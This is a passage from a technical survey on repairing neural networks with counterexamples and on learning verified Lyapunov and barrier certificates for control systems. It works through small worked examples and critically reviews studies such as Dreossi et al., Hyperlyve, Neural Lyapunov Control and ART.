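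In the full algorithm, Bauer-Marquart and colleagues give each counterexample its own weight, starting at 1. After each training run, the program doubles the weights of the counterexamples that remain and resumes training from the current network. Boetius and colleagues start the weights at 1/16 and require a margin of 0.0001.

The one-weight model f(x) = θ − x with J(θ) = |θ| shows why a finite weight can be enough. Suppose the pool contains only x = 1, so s = θ − 1. Between θ = 0 and θ = 1, the sum to minimise is

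> θ + μ(1 − θ).

If μ is below 1, this sum is lowest at θ = 0 and the penalty has no effect. For any μ above 1, the sum is lowest at θ = 1, which is exactly the repair. Starting from μ = 1/16, the program must double μ five times to exceed 1.

The threshold is the rate at which J gets worse as the constraint gets stricter. Here, raising the required output by a small amount raises J by the same amount, so the threshold is 1.

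A squared penalty behaves differently. The sum is now θ + μ(1 − θ)², and for μ above 1/2 its minimum lies at

> θ = 1 − 1/(2μ).

With μ = 100 this gives 0.995, and no finite μ gives 1. The squared penalty's gradient shrinks with the violation, so close to θ = 1 it is always smaller than J's. Adding n copies of a labelled example to the training data has the same effect as a squared penalty with μ = n, which is why copying never repaired this model. The linear penalty's gradient stays the same however small the violation is. The squared penalty can work if a margin is added, because training can then fall slightly short of its target and still satisfy the property, but a margin of 0.0001 requires μ to reach 5,000.

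The linear penalty keeps its advantage only if the satisfaction function has a nonzero slope where it crosses zero. If a user described the same property with a function that equals −(1 − θ)² below θ = 1, the linear penalty would become a squared one.

In theory a weight far above the threshold does no harm, but in practice it can make gradient steps overshoot. With a step size of 0.01 and μ = 2, a step from just below θ = 1 overshoots by at most 0.01. With μ = 1,000, it can overshoot by almost 10, and J then takes about a thousand steps to bring θ back. This is a good reason to start with a low weight and double it, although each doubling requires another training run.

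The right starting weight also depends on the units of the satisfaction function, since multiplying the function by ten has the same effect as multiplying μ by ten. Boetius and colleagues recommend matching the starting weight to the size of the violations, which they expect to improve the repaired networks more than a different search method would. In their experiments, changing the search method hardly affected accuracy, but they do not report a comparison of starting weights.

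### What output to ask for

Adding counterexamples to the training data requires a target output for each one, which penalties do not need. Wei and colleagues derived these targets from the specification, Zavatteri and colleagues used the nearest permitted output, and Sivaraman and colleagues averaged the network's own predictions.

Using the nearest permitted output as the target requires the smallest change, but that output lies on the boundary of what the property allows, so a network that fits it imperfectly may still violate the property. In the one-weight model, this is the target of 0 at x = 1, which left θ at 1/2. A target of 1/2 gives θ = 1, the exact repair. A target of 2 gives θ = 2.5, which satisfies the property but reduces performance far more than necessary. The best target depends on how strongly J counteracts the change, which nobody knows in advance for a real network.

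A wrong label can do more damage than an imprecise one. This may be why Pulina and Tacchella's method worked better with labels from a simulator than with labels from the network itself, since the network's own outputs can hardly correct its errors.

Image classifiers have a subtler version of this problem. The loop normally gives an altered image the label of the original. If two images with different labels differ by less than 2ε in every pixel, some altered image lies within ε of both, and the network would have to give that image two different labels, which no retraining can achieve.

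Contradictory demands can also cause problems for penalties. As printed, the removal algorithm by Bauer-Marquart and colleagues doubles a counterexample's weight until the violation is gone. A weight that starts at 1 exceeds a million after 20 doublings, and by then the original task barely affects training. A limit on the number of doublings would prevent this, and a user who reached it would know to check the specification.

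### Rendered road scenes and error tables

A program that creates inputs can also label them, so nobody has to label them by hand. Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) used this approach in *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation* to retrain squeezeDet, a network that finds cars in road images. Their image generator pastes one to three cars onto a photograph of a road, chosen from 36 car models and 35 backgrounds. Its 14 settings determine the background, the cars and their positions, and the picture's brightness, sharpness, contrast and colour. Because the generator places the cars, it can also record the correct box around each one.

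An image counted as a counterexample if precision (the share of predicted boxes that are correct) or recall (the share of cars found) was below 0.75. Each image contained at most three cars, so missing even one brought recall below 0.75.

The original network, trained on 1,500 generated images, had a precision and recall of about 98% on ordinary test images. Dreossi and colleagues then collected 1,500 counterexamples with each of four sampling methods. They added half of each set to the training data and kept the other half for testing. The methods were:

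- uniform random sampling of the settings;
- uniform random sampling with a minimum distance of 0.5 between counterexamples, where the distance counts differing backgrounds and car models and adds the differences in the other settings;
- a Halton sequence, which spreads points more evenly than chance does;
- cross-entropy sampling, which updates the sampling distribution as it goes.

The comparison also included a network trained with ordinary data augmentation, which cropped, flipped and blurred half of the existing images. The table shows the results on a mixture of the counterexamples kept for testing, averaged over five experiments.

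| Change to the training data | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1% | 76.3% |
| Altered existing images | 69.9% | 81.4% |
| Random counterexamples | 77.0% | 88.2% |
| Random counterexamples, kept apart | 76.7% | 88.2% |
| Halton counterexamples | 79.8% | 88.3% |
| Cross-entropy counterexamples | 78.4% | 78.7% |

Counterexamples clearly helped more than altering existing images. But this does not show that an image has to be a counterexample to be useful, because no network in the comparison was trained on randomly chosen new images. Only about one random image in a hundred was a counterexample, so 750 random images would probably have helped less, though how much less is unknown.

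The test also exaggerates the gains. It consists entirely of images on which the original network failed, so almost any other network would do better on it. On ordinary test images, adding 750 random counterexamples raised precision from 98.5% to 98.7% and recall from 98.4% to 99.1%.

The evidence for diversity is mixed. Requiring a minimum distance between random counterexamples made no difference, perhaps because random points in 14 dimensions are rarely close together. Halton sampling gained almost three points of precision over random sampling. Dreossi and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of its images, but the search times they report are hard to reconcile with their counterexample counts. Finding a counterexample reportedly took 92 seconds with Halton sampling and 30 seconds with random sampling. Yet in 10,000 attempts Halton sampling found 287 counterexamples and random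 sampling found 103, so Halton sampling should have been faster unless each of its attempts took much longer.

They also varied the number of counterexamples, which few other studies have done. In the first round, they added 120, 255, 525 or 750 random counterexamples to the 1,500 original images. On new counterexamples from the same search, precision rose from 70% to 76%, 82%, 82% and 80%, respectively. Most of the benefit came from the first 255. The largest addition worked best in the second round and the second-smallest in the third, so no single proportion was best in every round.

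The search took about 6 hours in the first round, 14 in the second and 26 in the third, and they stopped the fourth after more than 50. They regard the growing difficulty as an informal sign of increasing assurance, but the sign is weak because a random search can miss a small region of failures for a very long time.

#### Steering the search

An *error table* records what the counterexamples have in common. Each row is one counterexample, and the columns list features such as the car model, the background, the brightness and the car's position. For features without a natural order, the program finds which combinations appear most often. For numerical features, it uses principal component analysis to find the direction in which the counterexamples vary most.

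In a table of 500 counterexamples, 13 showed a forest road with one white car facing away and the others facing the camera. Dreossi and colleagues conclude that the network fails to detect white cars driving away on forest roads. That is a useful hypothesis to test, but these scenes make up only 2.6% of the table, and we can't tell whether that share is high without knowing how common they are among all generated images.

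The numerical analysis has a similar weakness. It describes how widely the failures are spread without comparing them with the images the network handles correctly. The paper also interprets its results in opposite ways. It first says that a *small* value for a feature means the network is sensitive to that feature, then concludes that the network is sensitive to position, brightness and contrast because their values are *large*.

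Even so, the tables made the search more productive. When Dreossi and colleagues restricted sampling to the features identified using the tables, they found 329 counterexamples in 10,000 attempts, three times as many as with random sampling but only 15% more than with the Halton sequence, which needs no table.

Retraining on 250 of these targeted images gave a precision of 76.6% and a recall of 88.1% on the mixed test, about the same as retraining on 750 random counterexamples. Dreossi and colleagues take this as evidence that error tables allow smaller additions to the training set. However, in their first-round experiment, 255 random counterexamples also did as well as 750, so about 250 may have been enough even without the table.

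*VERIFAI* (2019) describes a toolkit for analysing systems with learned components. The toolkit gives users three ways to obtain retraining images from an error table: drawing rows at random, taking the rows most similar to one another, or generating new images from the principal components. Random draws preserve whatever variety the table has, while choosing similar rows concentrates training on one kind of failure.

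### One counterexample from every failing region

*Hyperlyve*, a tool by Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), keeps searching after it finds the first counterexample. It trains a network as a *Lyapunov function*, which proves that a physical system settles at a resting point. The function must be zero at that point, positive everywhere else, and decreasing along every path the system can take.

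A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and is linear within each one. Hyperlyve lists all the regions, checks them in parallel, and returns a counterexample from every region that fails. The next round of training then proceeds as follows:

1. If the function is not positive somewhere in a region, its lowest value lies at a corner, so the tool already has the worst point of that region.
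2. If the function fails to decrease, the verifier has returned only the first bad point it found. A local optimiser moves this point to where the function rises fastest nearby.
3. The counterexamples join those from earlier rounds.
4. The program adds a fresh set of evenly spread samples from the whole domain and trains on everything together.

The second step is a compromise between early-exit and worst-case search. It looks for a more severe violation but does not have to prove that none is worse. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues reported more successful repairs when their attack continued to its minimum instead of stopping at the first violation, though they gave no figures. For worst-case search with a verifier, the longer running time cancelled this advantage, but local optimisation avoids most of that extra time.

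The number of counterexamples falls sharply as training progresses. Yarbrough and colleagues report these counts for one early and one late round on each system:

| System | Early round | Late round |
|---|---|---|
| Two-variable test system, smaller domain | 5 | 2 |
| Two-variable test system, larger domain | 7 | 1 |
| Inverted pendulum | 7 | 2 |
| Lorenz system (three variables) | 221 | 1 |
| Robot arm with two joints | 545 | 1 |

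Collecting more counterexamples takes little time on the Lorenz system, where Hyperlyve found the first after about 2 seconds and the other 220 within the next 9. On the robot arm, finding the first counterexample took 2.4 seconds, but checking every region took 136. In the late rounds, a full check still took 12 seconds on the Lorenz system and 125 on the robot arm, but produced only one point to train on.

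Yarbrough and colleagues argue that training improves more with many counterexamples per round than with one. This is plausible for the early rounds, but they did not run the same loop with a single counterexample per round. Taking one point from each failing region also does not guarantee variety, because the regions can be small and adjacent. Their results therefore support the system as a whole but do not show how much the use of many counterexamples contributes.

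Studies from 2024 to 2026 still seem to lack controlled comparisons of the number, variety or weight of counterexamples. Zavatteri and colleagues, for instance, used fixed limits on the numbers of counterexamples and noisy variants.

### Near-duplicates and crowded pools

A cluster of similar counterexamples acts like a single counterexample with a large weight. Suppose a model has two parameters, θ₁ and θ₂, each of which must reach 1, and J = |θ₁| + |θ₂|. The pool contains 99 nearly identical counterexamples that require a larger θ₁ and one that requires a larger θ₂. With a common penalty weight μ, the cluster is corrected once μ exceeds 1/99, but the other counterexample is corrected only once μ exceeds 1. At that point, the cluster's penalty gradient is 99 times as large as necessary, and gradient steps overshoot correspondingly.

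Giving each counterexample its own weight reduces this problem, because SpecRepair stops doubling a counterexample's weight once the network gets it right. Requiring a minimum distance between counterexamples, as in the road-scene experiment, removes the duplicates before training. A margin also keeps later counterexamples away from earlier ones, for the reason given in the section on stopping conditions, but a margin of 0.0001 separates them only by a tiny distance.

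How counterexamples enter the loss determines whether a large pool of them can outweigh the original task. Under the linear penalty, a corrected counterexample adds nothing to the loss unless the network violates the property there again, so thousands can stay in the pool without affecting training. But a counterexample added as a labelled example keeps pulling the output towards its label even after the network satisfies the property.

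Hyperlyve's loss lies between these two. It replaces max(0, −s) with a smooth curve that still has a small gradient at points where the property holds, which encourages a margin. It averages over all points and gives counterexamples no extra weight. With the published settings, the gradient at a point that satisfies its condition by 0.5 is about 2% as large as at a clear violation. About 55 such points can therefore outweigh the single counterexample of a late round if their gradients point the other way.

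A large pool of counterexamples is not always harmful. In Dreossi and colleagues' third round, the added images could outnumber the 1,500 originals, yet precision and recall on ordinary test images stayed above 98%. In Zavatteri and colleagues' household-robot study, the runs that added the most examples had clearly higher test errors. Those runs added far more examples relative to the original data than Dreossi and colleagues did, but the labels also differed. The road images had correct labels and came from the same generator as the test images, while the robot examples were labeled to satisfy a rule, and those labels might not match how people would rate the scenes.

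## Case studies in control: learning stability and safety certificates

Control engineering uses these loops more than any other field, mostly for a different purpose. The benchmark networks in the previous sections performed a task, such as advising an aircraft, and the property limited how they did it. In control, the network being retrained is often a function that proves a physical system settles down or stays safe, provided the function meets certain conditions. Such a network has no task accuracy to lose in retraining because any function that meets the conditions will do, although some cover more starting states than others.

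### What the verifier checks

A system's *state* lists the numbers that describe it at one moment, such as a pendulum's angle and angular velocity. At an *equilibrium* the state does not change, and engineers usually choose coordinates that put it at zero. A Lyapunov function V, which proves that the system settles at the equilibrium, must satisfy

> V(0) = 0, and V(x) > 0 and V′(x) < 0 for every other state x,

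where V′(x) is the rate at which V changes as the system moves through x. V behaves like an energy that the system keeps losing and that runs out only at zero.

For the system x′ = −x, the function V = x² satisfies the condition. The slope of V is 2x, and multiplying it by the velocity, −x, gives V′ = −2x², which is negative everywhere except at zero.

Now suppose a learner proposes V = 3x² − x³ for states between −2.5 and 2.5. This V is positive everywhere except at zero, but V′ = 3x²(x − 2) is positive above x = 2. A worst-case search returns the counterexample x = 2.5, where V′ = 9.375. The system is stable, and the state moves steadily towards zero from there, but V first climbs from 3.125 to 4, so this V does not prove stability. If the learner may change the cubic term to −bx³, then V′ = 3x²(bx − 2), which is negative at the counterexample only if b is below 0.8.

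A system that meets the conditions on a limited domain can still leave that domain. To rule this out, engineers use a set of the form V ≤ β that lies entirely inside the domain. Because V keeps falling, the system cannot leave this set, so the set is a certified *region of attraction*, meaning that every state in it leads to the equilibrium. With b = 0.5, the largest such set runs from about −1.69 to 2.5, although every state of this system moves to zero.

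A *barrier function* h proves safety instead of stability. The states with h(x) ≥ 0 form a set that must contain no forbidden state, and within that set the verifier checks that

> h′(x) ≥ −αh(x), for some constant α > 0.

So h may decrease inside the set, but only slowly near the edge, and it cannot decrease on the edge itself, where h = 0. The system therefore cannot leave the set. For x′ = −x, the function h = 1 − x² has h′ = 2x², which is never negative, so a state between −1 and 1 stays there. If the controller has not been chosen yet, a *control barrier function* only requires that at each state some permitted action satisfies the inequality.

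### Learning a controller together with its proof

Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, train a controller and a Lyapunov network at the same time. The controller starts from a standard design that works close to the equilibrium, because random starting values rarely led to good controllers. The Lyapunov network starts from random weights. The loss is the average, over sampled states, of

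> max(0, −V(x)) + max(0, V′(x)), plus V(0)².

After training, a solver called dReal searches the domain for states that violate the conditions. If it reports that none exist, that result is reliable. A state it returns may fall short of a violation by a small tolerance, but this is harmless because the state has no label and adds nothing to the loss if the conditions hold there. The loop adds the returned states to the training set and repeats until dReal finds none.

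| System | State variables | Training time | Search time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 25.5 | 0.6 |
| Vehicle following a path | 2 | 36.3 | 0.2 |
| Ducted fan (a hovering aircraft) | 6 | 1,455 | 51 |
| Balancing robot with two links | 4 | 6,000 | 458 |

The paper's table gives no unit for the times, which are presumably in seconds. Training accounted for more than 90% of the time in every case. Chang and colleagues report regions of attraction 300% to 600% larger than those of the standard design.

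The results for the two larger systems are weaker than the word "provable" suggests. After training converged, Chang and colleagues slightly relaxed the conditions for both systems to avoid numerical problems in dReal.

All four proofs also leave out a small ball around the equilibrium, where V and V′ are so close to zero that rounding errors can flip their signs. For the balancing robot, the paper defines this ball to have a radius of 0.1, in a domain with a radius of only 0.5.

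### Controllers that act in steps

A digital controller updates its commands at intervals, and a stability proof that assumes continuous updates can fail when the intervals are long. Suppose a controller sets the velocity to −x but updates it only every 2.5 seconds. From x = 1 the system moves to −1.5, then to 2.25, and keeps getting further from zero, although V = x² proves stability for continuous updates. The discrete-time condition therefore requires V to be lower at the next state than at the current one.

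*Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021) describes an early training loop for this setting, in which a mixed-integer solver either proves the Lyapunov conditions or returns counterexamples. The loop either adds these counterexamples to a growing training set or directly reduces the worst violation found. The method requires a neural network as its model of the physical system. Wu, Kantaros and colleagues (2023) say in *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems* that this assumption rarely holds in real systems.

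Their own verifier works with ordinary equations of motion. It encloses the equations between piecewise-linear bounds so that a mixed-integer solver can check them together with the ReLU networks for V and the controller. Because this check is slow, each round starts with a gradient attack, and the loop stops only when the solver has proved the conditions.

Wu and colleagues also prove a weaker guarantee for when the verifier skips a small ball around the equilibrium. They require V to fall by at least a fixed amount ζ in every step outside the ball. Since V cannot go below zero there, a system that starts at a state x₀ in the certified set must enter the ball within about V(x₀)/ζ steps. It may leave again, but if the equations and networks are not too steep, one step cannot take it far. The system therefore ends up close to the equilibrium, though not necessarily at it.

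Wu and colleagues tested the method on four systems. On path following, it was about ten times as fast as earlier neural methods and certified a region about ten times as large. They also report the first automatically produced controllers with a stability proof for a cart balancing a pole and for a simplified vertical take-off aircraft. The aircraft resembles the ducted fan of Chang and colleagues, so the second claim holds only if that earlier proof, which used relaxed conditions, is not counted. Removing either the solver or the gradient search made the results much worse.

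Some later methods use no solver during training. *Neural-NPV Control* (2026) generates its counterexamples by gradient search, on the grounds that exact solvers take too much computation. *PolarNet* (2026) describes solver-based and gradient-based search as variants of the same scheme, and mentions methods that gradually expand a region of attraction instead of collecting counterexamples.

### Certificates that guarantee an end

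None of these neural loops is guaranteed to stop, but loops that learn simpler certificates can be. Suppose the controller is fixed and V is a weighted sum of fixed functions, such as a polynomial with unknown coefficients. At any one state, V and V′ are then linear in the coefficients, so each counterexample rules out all coefficients on one side of a hyperplane. A *cutting-plane learner* tracks the remaining coefficients and always proposes the centre of that set.

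For example, if the candidate is V = 3x² − bx³ with b between 0 and 2, the learner first proposes b = 1, which fails. Even the least helpful counterexample, x = 2, where V′ is exactly zero, rules out every b from 1 upwards. The next proposal is b = 0.5, the centre of the remaining range, and it passes. A learner that changed b as little as possible would stay at the edge of that range, and an early-exit verifier could keep b above 0.8 forever. The one-weight model in the section on termination theorems stalled for this reason. That loop had to stay near the edge to preserve performance, but a certificate has no performance to preserve, so the learner can move to the centre.

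With one coefficient, each counterexample removes at least half of what is left. With more, a theorem by Grünbaum says that any flat cut that removes the centre of gravity of a convex set removes at least 1/e of its volume, about 37%. Suppose the n coefficients start in a ball of radius R and the valid ones include a ball of radius r. No counterexample can remove a valid choice, so the number of counterexamples k satisfies

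> rⁿ ≤ 0.632ᵏ · Rⁿ, and therefore k ≤ 2.2 · n · ln(R/r).

For five coefficients and R/r = 1,000, the bound is 76 counterexamples, even with an early-exit verifier. If the loop needs more, no valid ball of radius r exists. The bound grows linearly with the number of coefficients, n, whereas the packing bounds in the section on stopping conditions grow exponentially. Computing an exact centre of gravity is hard in high dimensions, so practical learners use other centres, which have weaker guarantees.

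Chang and colleagues point out that some very simple stable systems have no polynomial Lyapunov function of any degree. They also note that earlier loops that used polynomials could not learn an explicit controller and V together, because the condition on V′ would then multiply the controller's unknowns by those of V.

A deep network loses the guarantee for a similar reason. It multiplies the weights of different layers, so a counterexample no longer makes a flat cut. The remaining weights can form a curved set or several separate pieces, and the centre of such a set may lie outside it. Gradient training just searches for nearby weights with a low loss. Training only the last layer would restore the guarantee, because V is linear in those weights, but the frozen layers may not be able to express a valid V.

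### Barrier functions under disturbances

Shakhesi, Katriniok and Heemels (2025), in *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Robust Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, allow for disturbances such as gusts of wind. If a disturbance moves the state by at most w in each step, and h changes by at most L per unit of distance, the disturbance can lower h by at most Lw. They therefore require that at every state with h(x) ≥ 0, some permitted action satisfies

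> h(next state without disturbance) ≥ (1 − γ)h(x) + Lw,

with γ between 0 and 1. At run time, a small optimisation problem picks the action closest to what the normal controller wants among those that satisfy the inequality. To keep this fast, h is a polynomial of degree two. A neural network supplies actions during training, and the method discards it afterwards.

The verifier divides the state space into boxes and computes the best action for the centre of each one. If even that action fails there, the centre is a counterexample. Otherwise, the verifier tries to prove that the same action works throughout the box, and splits the box if it cannot. Once a box becomes too small to split, the verifier returns its centre as a possible counterexample. The verifier never accepts an invalid barrier, though this last step means it may reject a valid one.

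Retraining can remove a counterexample unhelpfully, by shrinking the set h ≥ 0 until the state lies outside it. Shakhesi and colleagues therefore add a loss term that penalises sets that are too small. The loop stops when it produces a proof or reaches a time limit. Although h is linear in its coefficients, the cutting-plane guarantee does not apply, because gradient descent trains h together with the network.

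The loop took about 8 minutes for a system with two state variables and disturbances of up to 0.04, and about 12 minutes for a cart balancing a pole, which has four state variables. The second result is weaker evidence about scaling than it appears, because the safety limit concerns only the pole's angle and angular velocity, whose equations do not involve the cart's position or speed. The problem is therefore effectively two-dimensional, and its equations include no disturbance. Shakhesi and colleagues say that verification time grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

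### Exact checks, region by region

Hyperlyve, the tool by Yarbrough and colleagues, checks V separately in each of its linear regions. The slope of V is constant within a region, so any nonlinearity in V′ comes from the equations of motion. This makes the bounds much tighter than bounds computed over the whole domain at once. The check is complete if it can split regions without limit.

They compared the full loop with Fossil and LyZNet, which both use dReal, and with a two-stage method built on α,β-CROWN. The table gives the total time in seconds, with a one-hour limit.

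| System | State variables | Regions | Hyperlyve | Fossil | LyZNet | Two-stage method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test system, smaller domain | 2 | 73 | 8 | 12 | 225 | 410 |
| Test system, larger domain | 2 | 246 | 19 | timeout | 175 | timeout |
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 37 | 11 | 703 | 318 | 595 |
| Lorenz system | 3 | 10,868 | 43 | timeout | 251 | 425 |
| Robot arm | 4 | 3,010 | 3,194 | timeout | timeout | error |
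| Epidemic model | 3 | 85 | 7 | 3 | 150 | not run |
| Epidemic model | 5 | 46 | 10 | 112 | not run | not run |
| Epidemic model | 10 | 107 | 77 | timeout | not run | not run |

The robot arm is the most impressive case, although the loop took most of the hour. Hyperlyve checked the arm's finished Lyapunov function in 143 seconds, while α,β-CROWN and another leading verifier, Vibecheck, both timed out. Late in training, Hyperlyve found a counterexample for the arm in 13 seconds, while α,β-CROWN took 3,160 seconds. On the Lorenz system, Vibecheck checked the finished function slightly faster than Hyperlyve.

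The ten-variable result is less impressive than the dimension suggests. Infection levels in the epidemic model cannot be negative, and if the infection dies out, a suitably weighted sum of the levels is normally a Lyapunov function. A nearly linear V is therefore enough, which probably explains why the network has only 107 regions.

The tools also prove different things. LyZNet and the two-stage method certify a region of attraction. Hyperlyve checks the Lyapunov conditions throughout a given box, and Yarbrough and colleagues count the whole box as certified. But a system can leave a box even while V is decreasing. For example, their two-variable test system is x₁′ = −x₁ + x₁x₂, x₂′ = −x₂. From the corner (10, 10) of the smaller domain, x₁ grows to about 8,100 before it returns, far outside the region where V has been checked. This system does return to zero from every starting point, but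 the check on the box does not prove it. A proof would need a level set of V inside the box, as in Chang and colleagues' definition, or a separate check that the system cannot cross the sides.

Two other differences affect the comparison. Hyperlyve only verifies fixed controllers, whereas some of the other tools can also design them. It also excludes a much smaller region around the equilibrium, extending 10⁻⁶ from the centre in each direction, compared with roughly 10⁻⁴ to 0.1 for the others.

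### Valid but hard to verify

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a tutorial, recommends training on bounds to make networks easier to verify, and notes that training on counterexamples typically needs a specially designed starting point. In the one comparison it gives, for a two-dimensional model of a quadrotor drone, α,β-CROWN verified a network trained on bounds five times as fast as one trained on counterexamples. The tutorial does not give the underlying times or the number of networks, so this is only an indication.

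Training on counterexamples alone can produce a certificate that is valid but hard to verify, as the candidate V = 3x² − bx³ shows. Both b = 0.79 and b = 0.4 give a valid proof, but at x = 2.5, V′ is about −0.5 for b = 0.79 and −18.75 for b = 0.4. A verifier whose bounds are off by 1 can prove the b = 0.4 case immediately but has to split the domain further for b = 0.79. A loop that stops correcting V as soon as the counterexamples disappear can stop at either value. A margin at the counterexamples or a bound-based loss would push b lower.

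### What the proof assumes about the system

All these certificates are proofs about equations, so they apply to a physical machine only as far as the equations describe it. Chang et al. and Yarbrough et al. assume the equations are exact. Hyperlyve also requires them to be smooth, with a single equilibrium in the domain. Wu et al. need a known limit on how fast the equations' values can change between nearby states.

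A small modelling error can invalidate the conclusion. Suppose the model is x′ = −x but leaves out a constant force, so the true system is x′ = −x + 0.5. With V = x², the true rate of change is V′ = −2x² + x, which is positive between 0 and 0.5. The true system settles at 0.5, although the verifier correctly proved that the modelled system settles at 0.

Shakhesi and colleagues' extra term Lw covers such errors if they shift the state by no more than w per step. *Neural-NPV Control* instead addresses variation in the system's parameters. Its controller and Lyapunov network depend on those parameters, and training searches for counterexamples over the whole range of parameter values as well as states. The engineer has to supply both the bound w and the parameter range, and the verifier cannot check either against the real machine.

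## Training on bounds over a partitioned input domain

Certified training corrects a network using a verifier's bounds on the network's outputs instead of individual counterexamples. It divides the input domain into cells, computes bounds for each cell, adjusts the weights to make the bounds satisfy the property, and splits the cells whose bounds still fail.

### False alarms

The simplest bounds come from *interval arithmetic*, which computes a lowest and a highest value for each unit separately. Take the function

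> f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

for x between −1 and 1, and require it to stay at or below 1. The function equals |x|, so the property holds. But each ReLU can take any value from 0 to 1 on this interval, and interval arithmetic adds the two maxima to get an upper bound of 2. This is a false alarm, because no single x makes both units equal to 1.

A verifier would only return "unknown" here, but training would change the network in response to the false alarm. Suppose training can multiply the output by a weight w that starts at 1. The upper bound is then 2w, and lowering it to 1 sets w to 1/2, which halves every output even though the original network was already correct.

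Splitting the interval at 0 proves the property with w still at 1. On the left cell the first ReLU is 0 and the second is at most 1, and on the right cell these values are swapped, so both cells have an upper bound of 1.

*Linear bounds*, which enclose each ReLU between straight lines, don't need the split here. The upper lines are 0.5(x + 1) for the first ReLU and 0.5(1 − x) for the second, and their sum is exactly 1. The x terms cancel because linear bounds preserve each unit's dependence on x, which interval arithmetic discards. Linear bounds still produce false alarms on other functions, so splitting remains necessary. According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, similar lines exist for sines and products, so a program can bound expressions that contain a physical system's equations of motion.

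A *reachability-based loss* extends the idea to multiple time steps. The program computes a box containing every state the system can reach in one step, uses that box as the starting set for the next step, and penalises any box that overlaps the unsafe states. However, the errors compound. If a system rotates its state by 45 degrees per step and the starting set is a square, each new box is √2 times as wide as the last. After eight steps, the true set is the original square again, but the box is 16 times as wide. Conditions that compare each state only with the next one, such as the Lyapunov condition, avoid this compounding.

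### ART step by step

*ART* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) combines a bound-based loss with splitting the input domain during training. Its example is a small network in a car that uses the approach speed v and angle θ of an object on the radar to decide whether to report or ignore it. When v is between 0 and 5 and θ is between 0.5 and 2.5, the object is in front of the car and not moving away, so "report" must score higher than "ignore".

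Over this whole region, interval arithmetic shows that "report" scores at least −4.25 and "ignore" at most 7.625. The loss is based on the gap between these bounds, 11.875, which the paper divides by √2 to turn it into a distance. The true worst gap is 6.375, at v = 5 and θ = 0.5, so the network does violate the property, but the bounds overestimate the violation. Splitting both input ranges in half gives four cells, and the largest gap between bounds falls to 9.125.

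In general, a cell's loss is the largest distance from any output within its bounds to the outputs that the property permits. If the property joins several conditions with "and", the method takes the largest of their distances, and for "or" it takes the smallest. Each pass then works as follows:

1. Compute the loss of every cell and add them up. Also compute the ordinary accuracy loss on labelled training data.
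2. If the cells' total is zero and the accuracy loss is below a chosen limit, return the network.
3. Otherwise, take a gradient step that reduces the sum of the two losses.
4. Pick the k cells with the largest losses. Cut each one in half along the input for which the cell's width times the loss's sensitivity to that input is greatest.
5. Repeat with the new weights and the new cells.

In the radar example, the largest loss reached zero after 11 passes, with 76 cells.

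The correctness theorem guarantees that any network the algorithm returns satisfies the property, but not that the algorithm will return one. A total loss of zero means that every output within each cell's bounds is acceptable. The bounds enclose the network's real outputs, and the cells cover all the allowed inputs because splitting a cell loses none of it. The last loss computation therefore proves the property, and the cells with their bounds can serve as a certificate. A strict condition such as "report scores higher than ignore" needs a small margin, since a tie also has a distance of zero.

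### What ART achieved

Lin and colleagues tested ART on the 45 ACAS Xu aircraft networks, using linear bounds. Each network had to satisfy all the safety properties that apply to it. The program created up to 5,000 cells before training and then split up to 200 more per pass. They measured accuracy as agreement with the original network on randomly sampled inputs, as in other repair experiments on these networks.

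| Networks | Splitting | Proved safe | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 that violated a property | Yes | 100% | 96.10% |
| 36 that violated a property | No | 94.44% | 94.45% |
| 9 that were already safe | Yes | 100% | 96.25% |
| 9 that were already safe | No | 88.89% | 94.29% |

Splitting improved both safety and accuracy, and raised the average training time only from 58 to 69 seconds. However, training also changed the nine networks that were already safe, which afterwards gave different advice on nearly 4% of inputs. The experiment does not show how much of this change came from the bounds and how much from retraining on only 10,000 sampled inputs.

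Leino, Fromherz and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification*, report a larger accuracy loss for ART. In their comparison, ART makes all 45 networks safe but loses nearly six percentage points of accuracy, even on the networks that were already safe. Their accuracies, 94.4% and 94.3%, match those Lin and colleagues give for ART *without* splitting, but the perfect safety record is from the version *with* splitting. Leino and colleagues may have copied the accuracies from the wrong rows instead of running ART again. The comparison is therefore weak evidence for a six-point loss, and the original results suggest a loss of a little under four points.

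Leino and colleagues propose a different remedy, an extra layer that reorders the network's scores whenever they break a rule. It covers nine of the ten ACAS Xu properties, adds about a quarter of a millisecond per prediction, and needs no retraining. They report 100% accuracy for it, but none of their test inputs broke a rule in a way that required changing the top advisory, so they did not test whether such changes reduce accuracy.

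Lin and colleagues also compared ART with training on points. They retrained eight of the networks on all the counterexamples from an external verifier, and separately on 5,000 points sampled from the properties. Both approaches failed to enforce the properties in most cases. The team stopped the counterexample runs after 20 epochs because they saw no further improvement.

They conclude that counterexample-guided training is difficult, but later work has weakened this conclusion. Boetius and colleagues succeeded with φ₂, which suggests that the failures came partly from the removal step and not only from the use of points. However, each of their repairs covered only one property.

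ART does not always succeed. On a network that predicts collisions between two vehicles, it proved 481 of 500 robustness properties and then got stuck in a local minimum. The original network satisfied only 328 but was 99.9% accurate, compared with 96.8% for the network ART trained. Without splitting, ART proved 420 properties at an accuracy of 86.3%.

### One action per cell

*Trainify* (Jin, Tian and colleagues, 2022) uses cells to train controllers by reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns from rewards. The network receives the lower and upper limits of the cell that contains the state, rather than the exact state, so it chooses the same action everywhere in that cell. The verifier can therefore run the network once per cell instead of bounding the network's output, and only has to work out where the chosen action can lead.

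One of their tasks is to drive a car out of a valley to a hilltop at position 0.45. Suppose a cell covers positions from 0 to 0.2 and velocities from 0 to 0.02, and the network chooses a push of 0.001 to the right. Under the equations of motion, the next position is between 0 and 0.22 and the next velocity is between about −0.0015 and 0.019. (The paper prints −0.0035 to 0.0165, apparently because of a sign error.) Every cell that overlaps this box counts as a possible successor.

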